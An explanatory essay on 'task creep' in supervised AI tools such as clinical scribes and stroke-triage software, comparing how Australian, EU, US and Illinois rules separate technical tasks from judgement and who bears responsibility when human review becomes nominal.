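# Task Creep in Supervised AI Tools and the Liability of the Supervising Person

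## The tool, its supervisor and the kinds of responsibility

Many organisations use AI tools for narrow jobs such as transcribing a conversation, sorting applications or flagging a suspicious scan, usually on the understanding that a person supervises the tool and makes the decisions. Technical tasks reproduce, format, measure or retrieve information, while judgement tasks settle what matters in a case, what conclusion follows or what someone should do. Task creep is the growth of a tool's actual role from technical tasks to judgement tasks without a fresh decision to allow it. Supervision becomes nominal when it exists on paper but the supervisor cannot, or does not, influence the outcome. If a tool under nominal supervision contributes to harm, someone has to work out whether responsibility lies with the person who signed, the employer or the company that made the tool.

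### A clinic and its scribe

Suppose a clinic buys an ambient scribe, software that picks up a consultation through a microphone and drafts the doctor's note. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then enters the patient's record. The attraction is the time saved, which NHS England's *NHS backs AI notetaking* (2026) estimates at up to two or three minutes per consultation. This saving depends on quick checking, because a doctor who played back the whole recording to verify each note would lose more time than the software had saved.

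The doctor is the supervising person here. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* makes whoever uses the scribe accountable for the accuracy of what goes into the record, and requires them to check the notes every time, soon enough for the review to be meaningful.

The supervising doctor is also the tool's user, which is a different role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system's output, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using the system for a specific task. It treats "user" and "overseer" as roles that one person can fill at the same time. In its radiology example, several people share the work: the radiologist uses the tool and can override it, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for decline in the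 tool's performance. In a small clinic, the doctor may be the only person available to do all of this.

The clinic is the deploying organisation, which EU law calls the deployer. In July 2026 NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), Britain's medical device regulator, wrote to health service bodies about scribes. Under their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), these organisations remain responsible for safe deployment. Their boards should make sure that staff receive training, that the organisation understands each product's intended purpose, and that someone reviews any change in functions that could alter the product's regulatory status. The intended purpose is the use for which the maker presents the tool and for which it was assessed or approved.

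The maker, called a provider or manufacturer in EU law, is the company that develops the scribe and puts it on the market. NHS England keeps a registry of self-certified scribe suppliers. According to the second version (since updated) of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England makes only preliminary checks that the evidence is complete and endorses none of the companies. Much of the testing therefore falls to the clinic and the doctor.

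The scribe often runs on another company's general-purpose language model. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, summarises a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology. The taskforce's list of participants includes data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and the people the system affects. The scribe's maker is the application developer on that list.

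### Four stages of a decision

To judge whether a tool's role has grown, we need a way to describe that role. The standard one comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. The model was meant to help decide which functions to automate and how far. The paper also stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

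A plain transcriber belongs to the first stage. It turns sound into text, and the doctor can compare the text with what she remembers of the conversation.

A risk score belongs to the second. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, the tool analyses head CT scans for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. It does not recommend surgery. The radiologist or emergency clinician interprets the image and decides on treatment.

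A tool that gives a ranked recommendation has reached the stage of choosing. It might list three treatments in order of preference, or forty job applicants from best to worst. A person still picks, but from a list that the tool has ordered and often shortened.

An AI agent, which is software that carries out a task over several steps with little human direction, can also cover the last stage by sending the order for a blood test or a medicine. If the agent requires approval before it sends the order, that approval is the last check before something happens to the patient. If it doesn't, the supervisor can only try to undo the order afterwards.

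Each stage can be automated to different degrees. For the choosing stage, Parasuraman and colleagues used a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. In the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the option unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the top, it acts without regard to the person. The one-level step from approval to veto means that when the supervisor does nothing, the computer acts instead of waiting.

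Scribes can span all four stages, although their name fits transcription much better than the more advanced functions. NHS England says scribes may convert speech to text, summarise the transcript, link terms to clinical codes, fill in health records and suggest actions such as referrals. In the July 2026 letter, NHS England says it expects more advanced actions to follow, including orders for medicines and diagnostic tests.

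The model sorts tools by function, which is a poor guide to their influence, and this limit matters for task creep. The model classes a summary as analysis rather than decision-making. But if the summary omits the chest pain that a patient mentioned in passing, another doctor who relies on the record a month later will choose a treatment without knowing about it. Regulators do not simply follow the four stages when they draw the line between technical work and judgement.

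The supervisor's job changes along with the tool's, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes in a position paper that draws on earlier research. With a conventional risk score, the person had one output to check for correctness. Generated text is harder to check because there is often no single right answer to compare it with. An agent produces plans, intermediate results and actions faster than anyone can properly review them, and its user has to keep granting permissions at the same time. "A person approves the output" can describe all three situations, though the work involved is very different.

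### Why narrow roles with a supervisor are popular

A maker may face lighter regulation if it describes its tool as having a narrow role, with a clinician reviewing the output. Under guidance that the MHRA published in July 2026, some scribes are not regulated as medical devices if their makers intend them only to transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This exemption does not cover products for diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions. In the EU, as Gaube and colleagues point out, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to deal with risks that remain after technical safeguards.

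A supervisor also reassures the people the tool is used on. The University of Calgary offers doctors a script for obtaining patients' consent to an AI scribe. The doctor explains that the draft may contain errors and promises, "I will review, edit, and approve the note". That promise is probably the most important line for a patient who is uneasy about the software.

The arrangement also keeps a named person answerable. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing – The AI Scribe* describes the scribe as a documentation tool and leaves the clinician who bills for the visit to vouch for the final note. American regulators seem to agree. *Using AI medical scribes*, a guide from the medical liability insurer TMLT, reports that the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians fully responsible for their documentation, whatever produced it.

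The clinic has these advantages from the day it names a supervisor, even if that person never catches an error. Mitchell and colleagues object that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that the burden currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack most of the means to carry it.

### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Suppose a patient tells the doctor that she is allergic to penicillin. The scribe's draft reads "no known allergies", and the doctor approves it without reading it. Three months later a colleague relies on the record and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction. "Responsible" has several meanings, and who is responsible here depends on which one is meant.

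Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses of responsibility, which they adapt from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. The broadest is causal responsibility, which a person or thing has for an event by being one of its causes, even if not the main one. They suggest that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. The faulty draft, the doctor's approval and the colleague's prescription all pass that test, and perhaps so does the clinic's decision to buy the scribe without testing it.

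Responsibility can also mean the tasks and duties that come with a role. The doctor's role includes checking the note, the clinic's role includes training her, and the maker has duties concerning the product's safety. Porter and colleagues consider a role fair only if its duties are clear, suit the context, are within the person's practical power and do not conflict with their other duties. A clinic that demands careful review of every note but books patients back to back has trouble meeting the last two conditions.

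When people ask whose fault something was, they usually mean moral responsibility. On this account, an event is morally attributable to someone who caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others can expect. Our doctor meets these conditions if she had ten free minutes and spent them on her phone, but it is much less clear that she does if she had forty notes to approve before the end of her shift.

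Finally, legal liability means being subject to punishment or an order to pay compensation. The scribe cannot be liable because AI systems are not legal persons anywhere. Porter and colleagues add that AI systems cannot be blameworthy either, because they cannot choose to act differently. A company can be liable and, on the prevailing philosophical view, also blameworthy.

Of the four kinds of responsibility, Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as necessary for both liability and blame, but sufficient for neither. The law has at least one exception. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that someone can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that it did nothing to cause. The two positions are compatible if the employer is seen as answering for harm its employee caused, but people can still be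 liable when nobody would blame them.

These distinctions help in reading official advice, which often mixes the different senses of responsibility. In *Why AI scribes still need human oversight*, the Health Professional Councils Authority tells clinicians in New South Wales, "You, and only you, are responsible for your records." That is clear enough as a statement about the clinician's role, but in many places it would be too strong as a statement about who can be liable when a record is wrong. NHS England, for example, warns NHS organisations that they may still be liable for claims that arise from AI products.

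### The legal routes

A harm or a breach of duty can lead to a legal sanction in several ways. The definitions below are simplified, and details differ between countries. The definitions of negligence, vicarious liability and criminal liability follow the common law, the legal tradition of England, the United States, Australia and other countries.

- Negligence makes a person liable for foreseeable harm that they caused to someone to whom they owed a duty of care, by falling below the standard of care, meaning the conduct that the law expects of a reasonable person or a reasonable member of a profession.
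- Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee committed in the course of the work, even if the employer was not at fault.
- Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness.
- Professional discipline is the power of a regulator or professional body to warn, restrict or exclude a member who falls short of its standards.
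- Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment for conduct that the law forbids, in general only if they acted with intention, knowledge or recklessness.

Negligence and vicarious liability both leave gaps. A negligence claim requires an injured person, so nobody can sue a doctor who approves every note unread but, by luck, harms no one, though her regulator may still investigate. Whittaker explains that vicarious liability requires an employee to have acted wrongfully while using the AI system, because the system is not a legal person and no one can be vicariously liable for its own failure. If the doctor had read the note with reasonable care and the error was too plausible to notice, the clinic would not be vicariously liable, and the patient would have to rely on the clinic's own duties or on a claim against the maker.

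Contracts can affect who finally pays, but not who is to blame. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA) advises doctors to check that their agreement with a scribe vendor has no clause that shifts all the risk to the doctor.

Any arrangement like the clinic's raises two questions. The first is whether the tool's role grows beyond the technical job the organisation bought it for. The second is who is responsible for the result when the supervisor's approval has become a formality, which is harder to answer if the role has grown. The doctor agreed to check a record of what the patient said. If the draft later includes a proposed diagnosis and a referral, her signature covers those too, even if nobody gave her the time, information or authority to judge them.

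## Where a technical task ends and judgement begins

A doctor who has agreed to check a record needs a way to notice when the draft starts to contain decisions. Writing down "my chest hurts when I climb the stairs" is a technical task, while writing "angina" is a judgement task because it interprets the pain. Most commercial tools do work between these two, and legislators and regulators have drawn the line in different places.

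### Five hard cases

Summarising is hard to classify as either a technical task or a judgement because a summary leaves things out. Suppose a tool condenses two hundred pages of records into half a page for a cardiologist, and omits a note from four years ago that the patient fainted while running. Unless she opens the full record, what she knows of the patient's history depends on what the tool included.

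Sorting referrals by urgency requires a view about which patients can safely wait, whereas any clerk could sort them by order of arrival. Ranking keeps every patient on the list, but if staff get through fifty cases a day and new ones keep arriving, they may never reach the patient in four-hundredth place.

Suggesting a billing code is clerical work if the doctor says "type 2 diabetes" and the tool looks up the matching code. But if the doctor mentions only metformin and high sugar readings, a tool that suggests the diabetes code has made a diagnosis. The code may stay in the record long after everyone has forgotten that the tool inferred it.

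Drafting a letter can mean turning a doctor's dictated points into polite prose. If the doctor didn't specify the urgency, the tool sets it when it writes one polite request, such as "please see this patient when convenient", rather than another, such as "please see this patient within two weeks".

Flagging an empty date-of-birth field requires no medical knowledge. Flagging a potassium result below the laboratory's limit applies a judgement that people made in advance. When a tool flags a patient who "looks like" earlier patients who deteriorated, it makes its own assessment. The absence of a flag matters too, because a busy reader may assume that an unflagged case is safe.

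To tell whether a task required judgement, it is more useful to ask what the tool had to work out for itself to produce the output than to look at the function's name, which indicates very little.

### The Australian table for scribes

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia. It treats a scribe as a medical device if the scribe has a therapeutic purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. Its guidance includes a table of common functions, six of which appear here in shortened form.

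| Function | Not a medical device | Medical device |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing patient history | Presents or organises complete information from the record | Selects, prioritises or analyses information to produce diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
| Summarising a record | Organises or summarises without assessing clinical significance | Selects, prioritises or interprets information to produce such suggestions |
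| Drafting referral letters | Communicates what the practitioner has already stated or documented | Adds diagnostic or treatment suggestions |
| Medical coding | Assigns codes for what the encounter already documented | Produces diagnostic conclusions or recommendations from the codes |
| Reference information | Retrieves material without applying it to a patient | Applies it to one patient's circumstances to produce suggestions |
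| "Insight" functions | Organises or communicates existing information | Produces diagnoses, prognoses, tests, treatments or follow-up that the practitioner had not identified |

Every entry in the right-hand column involves a new clinical conclusion or suggestion. The TGA applies the same idea in a worked example, where a coding tool stays outside the device rules because it matches codes only to conditions that someone explicitly mentioned. That example would not cover the metformin case.

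The table puts a summariser in the left-hand column if it doesn't assess clinical significance, and in the right-hand column if it selects information *to produce suggestions*. A tool that picks out the important parts of a record but suggests nothing fits neither description. In *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, a presentation for the regulator, Harradine draws the boundary at information about diagnosis, treatment or prognosis that nobody stated in the consultation, but this doesn't address omissions either.

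A disclaimer doesn't keep a tool out of the right-hand column. In one of the TGA's examples, the maker describes its scribe as purely administrative and includes a disclaimer that the tool makes no clinical suggestions. The scribe is still a medical device, because users can ask for "insights" that include possible diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material discusses this feature. A plain summariser also becomes a medical device if its maker advertises it as guiding diagnosis, even though the software does nothing new. The test therefore depends on both what the tool does and what its maker claims.

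The TGA exempts some decision support software from inclusion in its register but still regulates it as a medical device. The exemption applies if the software only makes recommendations to a health professional, does not replace clinical judgement, uses no information from another medical device and shows how it reached its recommendations.

### The European filter

The EU's AI Act begins with a list of uses. Its Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits and law enforcement, and names particular uses in each as high-risk. Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the wording that Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which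 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate with examples:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade that each applicant has applied for.
- It improves finished human work, for instance by pointing out contradictions in a completed decision. A tool that proposes a substantially different decision is not improving the first one.
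- It detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them. A public authority might compare completed eligibility checks with earlier ones, but a person must properly review any discrepancy before it changes a result.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as giving an official the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the particular case goes too far.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however modest its task, and none of the conditions exempts it. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height does not necessarily count as profiling, because it may involve no assessment or prediction.

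The draft deals with selection more directly than the Australian table does. According to the European Commission, a system that marks material as "useful" or "less useful" for the human assessment, or scores or ranks it, probably does more than a narrow procedural task. A visa tool may sort documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates, but it may not hide documents or rank them in a way that evaluates them. This is in some tension with the draft's treatment of searching as a preparatory task, because a search tool that puts the most relevant documents at the top has ranked them. An official with little time may read only the first few.

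A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer. The European Commission says human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but doesn't change the system's purpose. A provider can't avoid the category by splitting a system into modules that look harmless either, because under the draft they are assessed together if their joint output materially influences a decision. As in Australia, a disclaimer fails if the product's overall presentation promotes the excluded use.

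The provider makes the assessment itself, documents it and registers the exempt system in an EU database. Authorities can later reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

All of this interpretation is provisional because it rests on draft guidelines, which the European Commission published on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that adoption of the final version is planned by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding in any case, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties that depend on the classification start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

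### The American independent-review test

The American test is less concerned with keeping software away from judgement. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration interprets the Act's four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

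1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, about a patient or in general.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

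Two tools among the FDA's examples show how much depends on the fourth criterion. Both search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments for her patient. The cancer tool provides the full study reports, identifies the studies that best match the patient and explains the ranking, so it can stay outside the device rules. The depression tool doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies, and is a medical device. Both tools perform a judgement task by the definitions used here, since they rank treatments for a particular person.

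The FDA also considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. A stroke or sepsis alarm is therefore a device. According to commentary in the National Law Review, "time-critical" could describe many healthcare settings, which leaves makers with some uncertainty.

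The FDA's 2026 guidance is more relaxed than the 2022 version about software that recommends a single option. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. For example, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, for the radiologist to revise and finalise. If the software also reads the scan to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it. The summary could be identical in both cases, but only in the first has a person read the scan and written the findings.

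This test's weak point is that it concerns only whether a professional *could* review the recommendation. The FDA's examples assume a user with enough time and training. The maker can state that assumption on the label, but the clinic decides how much time the doctor has, and the software's legal status stays the same even if the doctor has ten seconds for each recommendation.

### The Illinois therapy law

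Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, allows licensed therapists to use AI for administrative and supplementary support. Administrative support covers scheduling, billing and general messages about logistics. Supplementary support is closer to the therapy itself and includes preparing client records and therapy notes, analysing anonymised data for trends, and organising outside resources or referrals. The therapist keeps full responsibility for the output. Before AI is used to support therapy in a session that is recorded or transcribed, the client must receive written notice and give consent.

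The Act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. It also bars them from letting AI generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans without their review and approval. This implies that a reviewed plan is acceptable, so the line between a technical task and judgement depends partly on the quality of the review. The Act allows therapists to use AI for therapy notes, although a good note of a fifty-minute session leaves out most of what the client said, and choosing what to leave out takes judgement.

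The four regimes give the supervisor's review different weight. In Illinois, approval can make an otherwise forbidden treatment plan permissible. The American test requires the software to make review possible, whether or not anyone carries it out. The Australian regulator expects clinicians to check a scribe's notes, but a scribe that adds diagnoses is a medical device even if they do check them. In the EU, review does not change the purpose for which a system is listed as high-risk.

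### The argument that selection is already judgement

Someone could object that all these lines are unstable, because even a modest tool has to choose what to pass on. The argument goes as follows:

1. A record or conversation contains more than the output can carry, so the tool must leave some things out or put some things first.
2. What to leave out depends on what matters in the case, and the words of the source don't settle that.
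3. Settling what matters in a case is a judgement task.
4. A tool that selects therefore performs a judgement task.
5. Almost every useful tool selects.
6. So no stable line separates technical tools from tools that judge.

The third premise is true by definition here, so the argument depends on the second and fifth premises and the final step. The second premise is too broad. A hospital can require every summary to list all current medicines and known allergies, and a tool that follows this rule selects information without working out what matters for the patient, because the people who wrote the rule have already done that. The premise is much stronger for a language model that must condense two hundred pages into a paragraph, since no one has decided in advance whether the fainting episode belongs there.

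The fifth premise holds even for some transcribers. Harradine places basic grammar changes on the permitted side of the Australian boundary, and these are usually harmless. But if a patient hesitates for a long time before saying that she feels safe at home, the hesitation could matter more than her words, and a tidied transcript will omit it.

The law can still draw a workable line between tools that differ by degree, much as it sets a speed limit even though driving does not become dangerous at exactly that speed. The best candidate for such a line is whether the tool adds a new conclusion. A reviewer can test for this by comparing the output with the source. If the draft includes "likely angina" and neither the doctor nor the patient mentioned angina, the tool has added a conclusion. This rule is compatible with the view that selection also involves judgement, because it regulates only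 the kind of judgement that is easier to find.

This reply has two problems. First, rewording can add a conclusion without seeming to add anything. "Chest pain on the stairs" can become "exertional chest pain" and then "exertional angina", by which point a symptom has become a diagnosis. Second, leaving something out can lead a reader to a conclusion the text never states. A cardiologist who sees no mention of fainting will probably assume that the patient hasn't fainted.

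The argument therefore seems right about what summarisers do but wrong about what rules can achieve. Asking whether a product draws new conclusions is a sensible way to decide which products need a regulator's attention, but an unregulated product may still shape much of the decision. The European draft partly reflects this, since it treats the label "useful" as more than procedural.

### One discharge summary under four tests

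A 74-year-old woman goes home after a week in hospital with pneumonia. Her record includes a radiologist's report that mentions low bone density, which no doctor has followed up. Three kinds of tool could draft her discharge summary. A template tool copies the diagnosis, medicines and appointments that the doctors have entered. A selective tool reads the whole record, selects what it predicts her family doctor will need, and leaves out the bone density finding. An advisory tool identifies the finding and suggests follow-up options, including a bone density scan.

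The EU and Illinois tests each need a slightly different scenario. Annex III does not list discharge summaries as such, and the European Commission confirms that the Article 6(3) exemption is unavailable to systems that are high-risk because of the rules for regulated products, such as medical devices. For the EU test, suppose that the tool is not high-risk on that ground, and that its maker also intends the summary to help a public authority decide whether the patient qualifies for home care, a public service of the kind Annex III covers. For the Illinois test, suppose that a psychotherapist uses a similar tool when a client finishes therapy.

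The template tool easily qualifies as technical in all four jurisdictions. It closely resembles one of the TGA's examples of a scribe that is not a medical device. In the EU, it performs a narrow procedural task. The FDA does not count software as decision support if it only displays or prints medical information. In Illinois, the tool is preparing a client record.

The regimes treat the advisory tool differently. In Australia it is a medical device, because the practitioner had not identified the need for follow-up, although it might qualify for the decision support exemption. In a very similar FDA example, software uses a patient's age, sex and radiologist's report to list follow-up options for low bone density. That software can stay outside the device rules if the doctor can review the basis for the list, but a version that read the X-ray itself could not. In the home care case, a tool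 that also assessed how much help the patient needs would be evaluating her case, which is more than preparation, and probably profiling her as well. The Illinois therapist could use a recommendation about further treatment only after reviewing and approving it.

The selective tool, which causes the family doctor to miss the finding, is the hardest to classify. The TGA's discharge summary example doesn't cover it, because that example assumes that the product does not determine what is relevant in the record. But the tool makes no suggestion either, so it doesn't fit the device column of the table. The FDA lists discharge papers among the acceptable outputs of decision support software, and its test concerns the basis of recommendations, which this summary doesn't make. Illinois would still treat the tool as preparing records. The clearest obstacle is in the EU, where choosing the useful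 parts of a file probably goes beyond a narrow procedural task, but this matters only because the summary is also used to make a decision about home care.

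## How a tool's job grows in practice

A regulator classifies a tool by what its maker intends and what it does at the time, but the tool's job can change afterwards. The clinic's AI scribe may gain a button that suggests diagnoses. Colleagues may start to treat its summaries as the patient's whole history, or the practice manager may stop checking a sample of notes against the recordings. Any of these changes can give the software a larger role in decisions without anyone deciding that it should have one.

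### What counts as task creep

Task creep is related to "function creep", an older term from research on surveillance and technology law. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) set out to define the older term because other scholars mostly hadn't. In an extract on The Living Library, he writes that they consider it too familiar to need explaining and use it to mean roughly that a system has gradually expanded beyond its original purpose. In an example from an AI Now Institute essay, a company installs a system to control workers' access to its grounds, then uses it to track attendance or detect who is wearing a face mask.

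Koops defines creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of thing rather than more of the same. It is imperceptible if it happens in steps that each look like ordinary growth, so that people who would have objected to the whole change never get a good moment to object. Koops draws on argumentation theory, which studies how people support and attack claims, to explain how people use the word in a debate. Someone who complains of "creep" is claiming that a development that looked steady has produced something new, and is asking for the discussion that should have taken place.

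Task creep is narrower than this in one respect, because it covers only growth from technical tasks to judgement tasks. A gate that starts to record attendance has a new function, but the task is still technical. If it starts to mark some workers as unreliable, that is task creep. In another respect task creep is wider, because a tool's role includes what people do with its output, so the role can grow even when the software doesn't change.

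Growth is creep only if nobody made a fresh decision to allow it. That decision has to come from the deploying organisation, and also from the regulator if the law requires approval, and whoever makes it has to know what the new function is. The maker's decision to release a feature is not enough, because makers decide to release every new feature, and none could then count as creep. A manager who installs a routine update without noticing that it contains a diagnostic feature has not decided to allow diagnosis by software.

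The same feature can therefore be task creep in one hospital and an approved expansion in another. Suppose the second hospital's board tests the feature on old cases, finds that doctors need four extra minutes to check its suggestions, and lengthens appointments. The tool's role has grown just as much there, and the board may have made a bad decision, but someone had an occasion to ask whether the doctors could supervise the larger role, which no one had at the first hospital.

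A decline in accuracy is different from task creep. If an AI scribe starts to mishear the names of medicines after an update, it is doing its old job worse. But if a tool takes on a judgement task that nobody allowed, that is task creep even if the tool performs the task very well.

Task creep is a change in a tool's role, whereas automation bias is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own reasoning. A tired doctor who approves one wrong dose in an AI scribe's note has shown automation bias, but the scribe's job has not changed. A hospital that drops the second reading of scans has enlarged the software's role, even if every remaining reader is alert and sceptical. The two often occur together, though. If a whole department gets used to accepting a tool's output and stops consulting anything else, that habit enlarges the tool's role.

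### Scribes that began to suggest diagnoses

A tool's job grows most visibly when its maker adds features. AI scribes in Australia are the best-documented case because the TGA, the country's medical device regulator, looked for such additions.

For the maker of an AI scribe, each addition is small. The scribe already has a transcript of the consultation and a language model that can answer questions about it, so adding a list of possible diagnoses takes little extra engineering. The maker can also argue that the doctor's position hasn't changed. In The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, a representative of the software company Best Practice says that a scribe that recommends a treatment path "is not actually deciding an outcome for you; it's presenting you with options".

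A list of suggested diagnoses may helpfully remind a doctor of a rare condition she had not thought of, and she can ignore it. But a shortlist influences the choice. The doctor agreed to check a transcript, which she could do from memory, whereas checking a list of diagnoses means working out what it has left out. The new options also appear inside a product that she has learned to trust for a different job.

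In July 2025 the TGA published *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of medical device software*, the result of a review that the Australian government had funded as part of a wider programme on AI safety. Users told the regulator that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond those the clinician had identified, according to a passage quoted in RACGP's *Little oversight*, an article from Australia's college of general practitioners. The passage summarises responses to a consultation, which according to Harradine drew 53 formal responses, and does not measure how often scribes do this.

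The TGA looked at the products themselves. TGA's *Digital Scribes*, its form for suppliers, describes scribes as once simple transcription tools that were rapidly gaining clinical inferences, recommendations and diagnostic suggestions. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that the regulator identified around 100 suppliers, sent them a voluntary survey and received 40 responses. The TGA then concentrated on the 12 most widely used scribes, including products from Heidi, Lyrebird and Microsoft.

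Eight of the 12 products had functions likely to meet the definition of a medical device. The TGA needed more information about another two and considered the last two unlikely to be devices. It added that many of the products had started as tools for transcription, documentation and administration, and that some suppliers might never have considered whether device rules applied.

The TGA picked the eight products for their popularity, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for all 100 or so suppliers. Successful companies may have more engineers and more features than small ones, in which case the share among the rest would be lower. But most patients encounter the popular products, so those are the right ones to examine if the aim is to prevent harm. The survey was also voluntary, and a supplier whose product might not comply with the rules had a reason not to answer.

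"Likely to meet the definition" is also not a ruling. It describes what a product can do, but not how many doctors use the function, whether they follow its suggestions or whether any patient was harmed. Some of the hospitals and practices that bought the eight products may have examined the extra functions and openly approved them. The result is therefore a count of products whose makers had equipped them for a larger role, which is a necessary part of this kind of creep but not all of it.

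The count also depends on each country's rules. Britain's MHRA (2026) lets an exempt scribe suggest codes for a clinician to review, whereas the function table from Australia's TGA is stricter about where the codes come from. The same scribe, if it infers a code from the patient's medicines, might therefore count as having outgrown its job in Australia but not in Britain.

The evidence of growth over time is weaker than the count, because the review examined the products only once. That evidence comes from the regulator's description of how the products began and from a speech by Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, at a conference in August 2026. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said the review had identified "scope creep", along with AI that influenced clinicians' decisions.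 She also said suppliers lacked controls to monitor foreseeable risks and had little feedback on how their products performed in use. Without those controls and that feedback, a maker might not know that its scribe's role had grown.

Duffy announced that after 12 months of discussion the regulator was moving to compliance action against companies that had supplied a scribe as a medical device without seeking approval. Under the TGA's form, a supplier of such a product may have to withdraw it or remove the features, and may need to get the device entered in the national register before offering them again. Even a supplier whose product passes must assess every new feature it adds. This makes the company that causes creep responsible for noticing it. That makes sense because the company knows about a new feature first, but it also has the most to lose by looking closely.

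Added features are easy to trace because they appear in release notes, price lists and advertisements, and a regulator can try them in the product. Some makers announce the direction years ahead. Heidi, the largest supplier in Australia, recently raised US$340 million to turn its transcription tool into what it calls a "care partner", and its chief executive told Information Age that the company was moving from documenting care to helping clinicians act on it. Such an announcement makes the change perceptible, in Koops's terms, at least to people who follow the industry, but a practice that bought a note-taker in 2024 still has to notice that the product has become something else.

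### Stroke software and the unflagged scan

A tool's role can grow without any change to the product if users read more into its output than the regulator has approved. The clearest official warning about this concerns software used to look for blocked arteries in the brain.

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries and a common cause of stroke. When a patient with a suspected stroke has a scan of the blood vessels, triage software analyses the images within minutes. If it finds signs of a blockage, it alerts the stroke team and moves the scan towards the front of the queue. Prioritising scans is already a judgement of sorts, but a limited one, because it affects only when a patient gets a diagnosis. Every scan stays in the queue, and a physician trained in imaging reads it and makes the diagnosis.

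In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers because it suspected that some were using brain-imaging software for more than its intended purpose. Its letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), reminds them that the software only flags suspected blockages in large brain arteries and must never replace a physician's interpretation. The software cannot rule out a blockage, and some products were neither designed nor tested for all the arteries in the brain. The FDA warned that using the software for diagnosis could lead to missed or delayed diagnoses, which could injure or kill patients.

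Users may treat an alert as proof of a blockage, but somebody will probably look at the images before the patient goes into surgery and catch the error. If users treat the absence of an alert as proof that the arteries are clear, nothing prompts anyone to look again soon.

How reliably a missing alert rules out a blockage depends on where the blockage is. The 2024 review *Artificial intelligence in ischemic stroke images* cites an evaluation in which Viz LVO, one of these products, detected 100% of blockages at the top of the internal carotid artery and 93% of those in the first segment of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain. In the second segment, where the artery has branched, it detected only 49%, so 51 out of 100 patients with a blockage there would get no alert.

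The same review reports that these rates were higher than those of manual clinical methods, so a doctor has reason to trust the software. But doing better than a person doesn't settle whether the software should work alone. Under the approved arrangement, a stroke can be caught by either the software's alert or a person's reading of the scan, and the second chance is lost if the team stops waiting for the reading. The review also calls Viz LVO an adjunct tool for stroke *diagnosis* and says it can reduce missed diagnoses. That description is understandable, but it shows how easily even published work can blur the distinction between diagnosis and the triage role the FDA describes.

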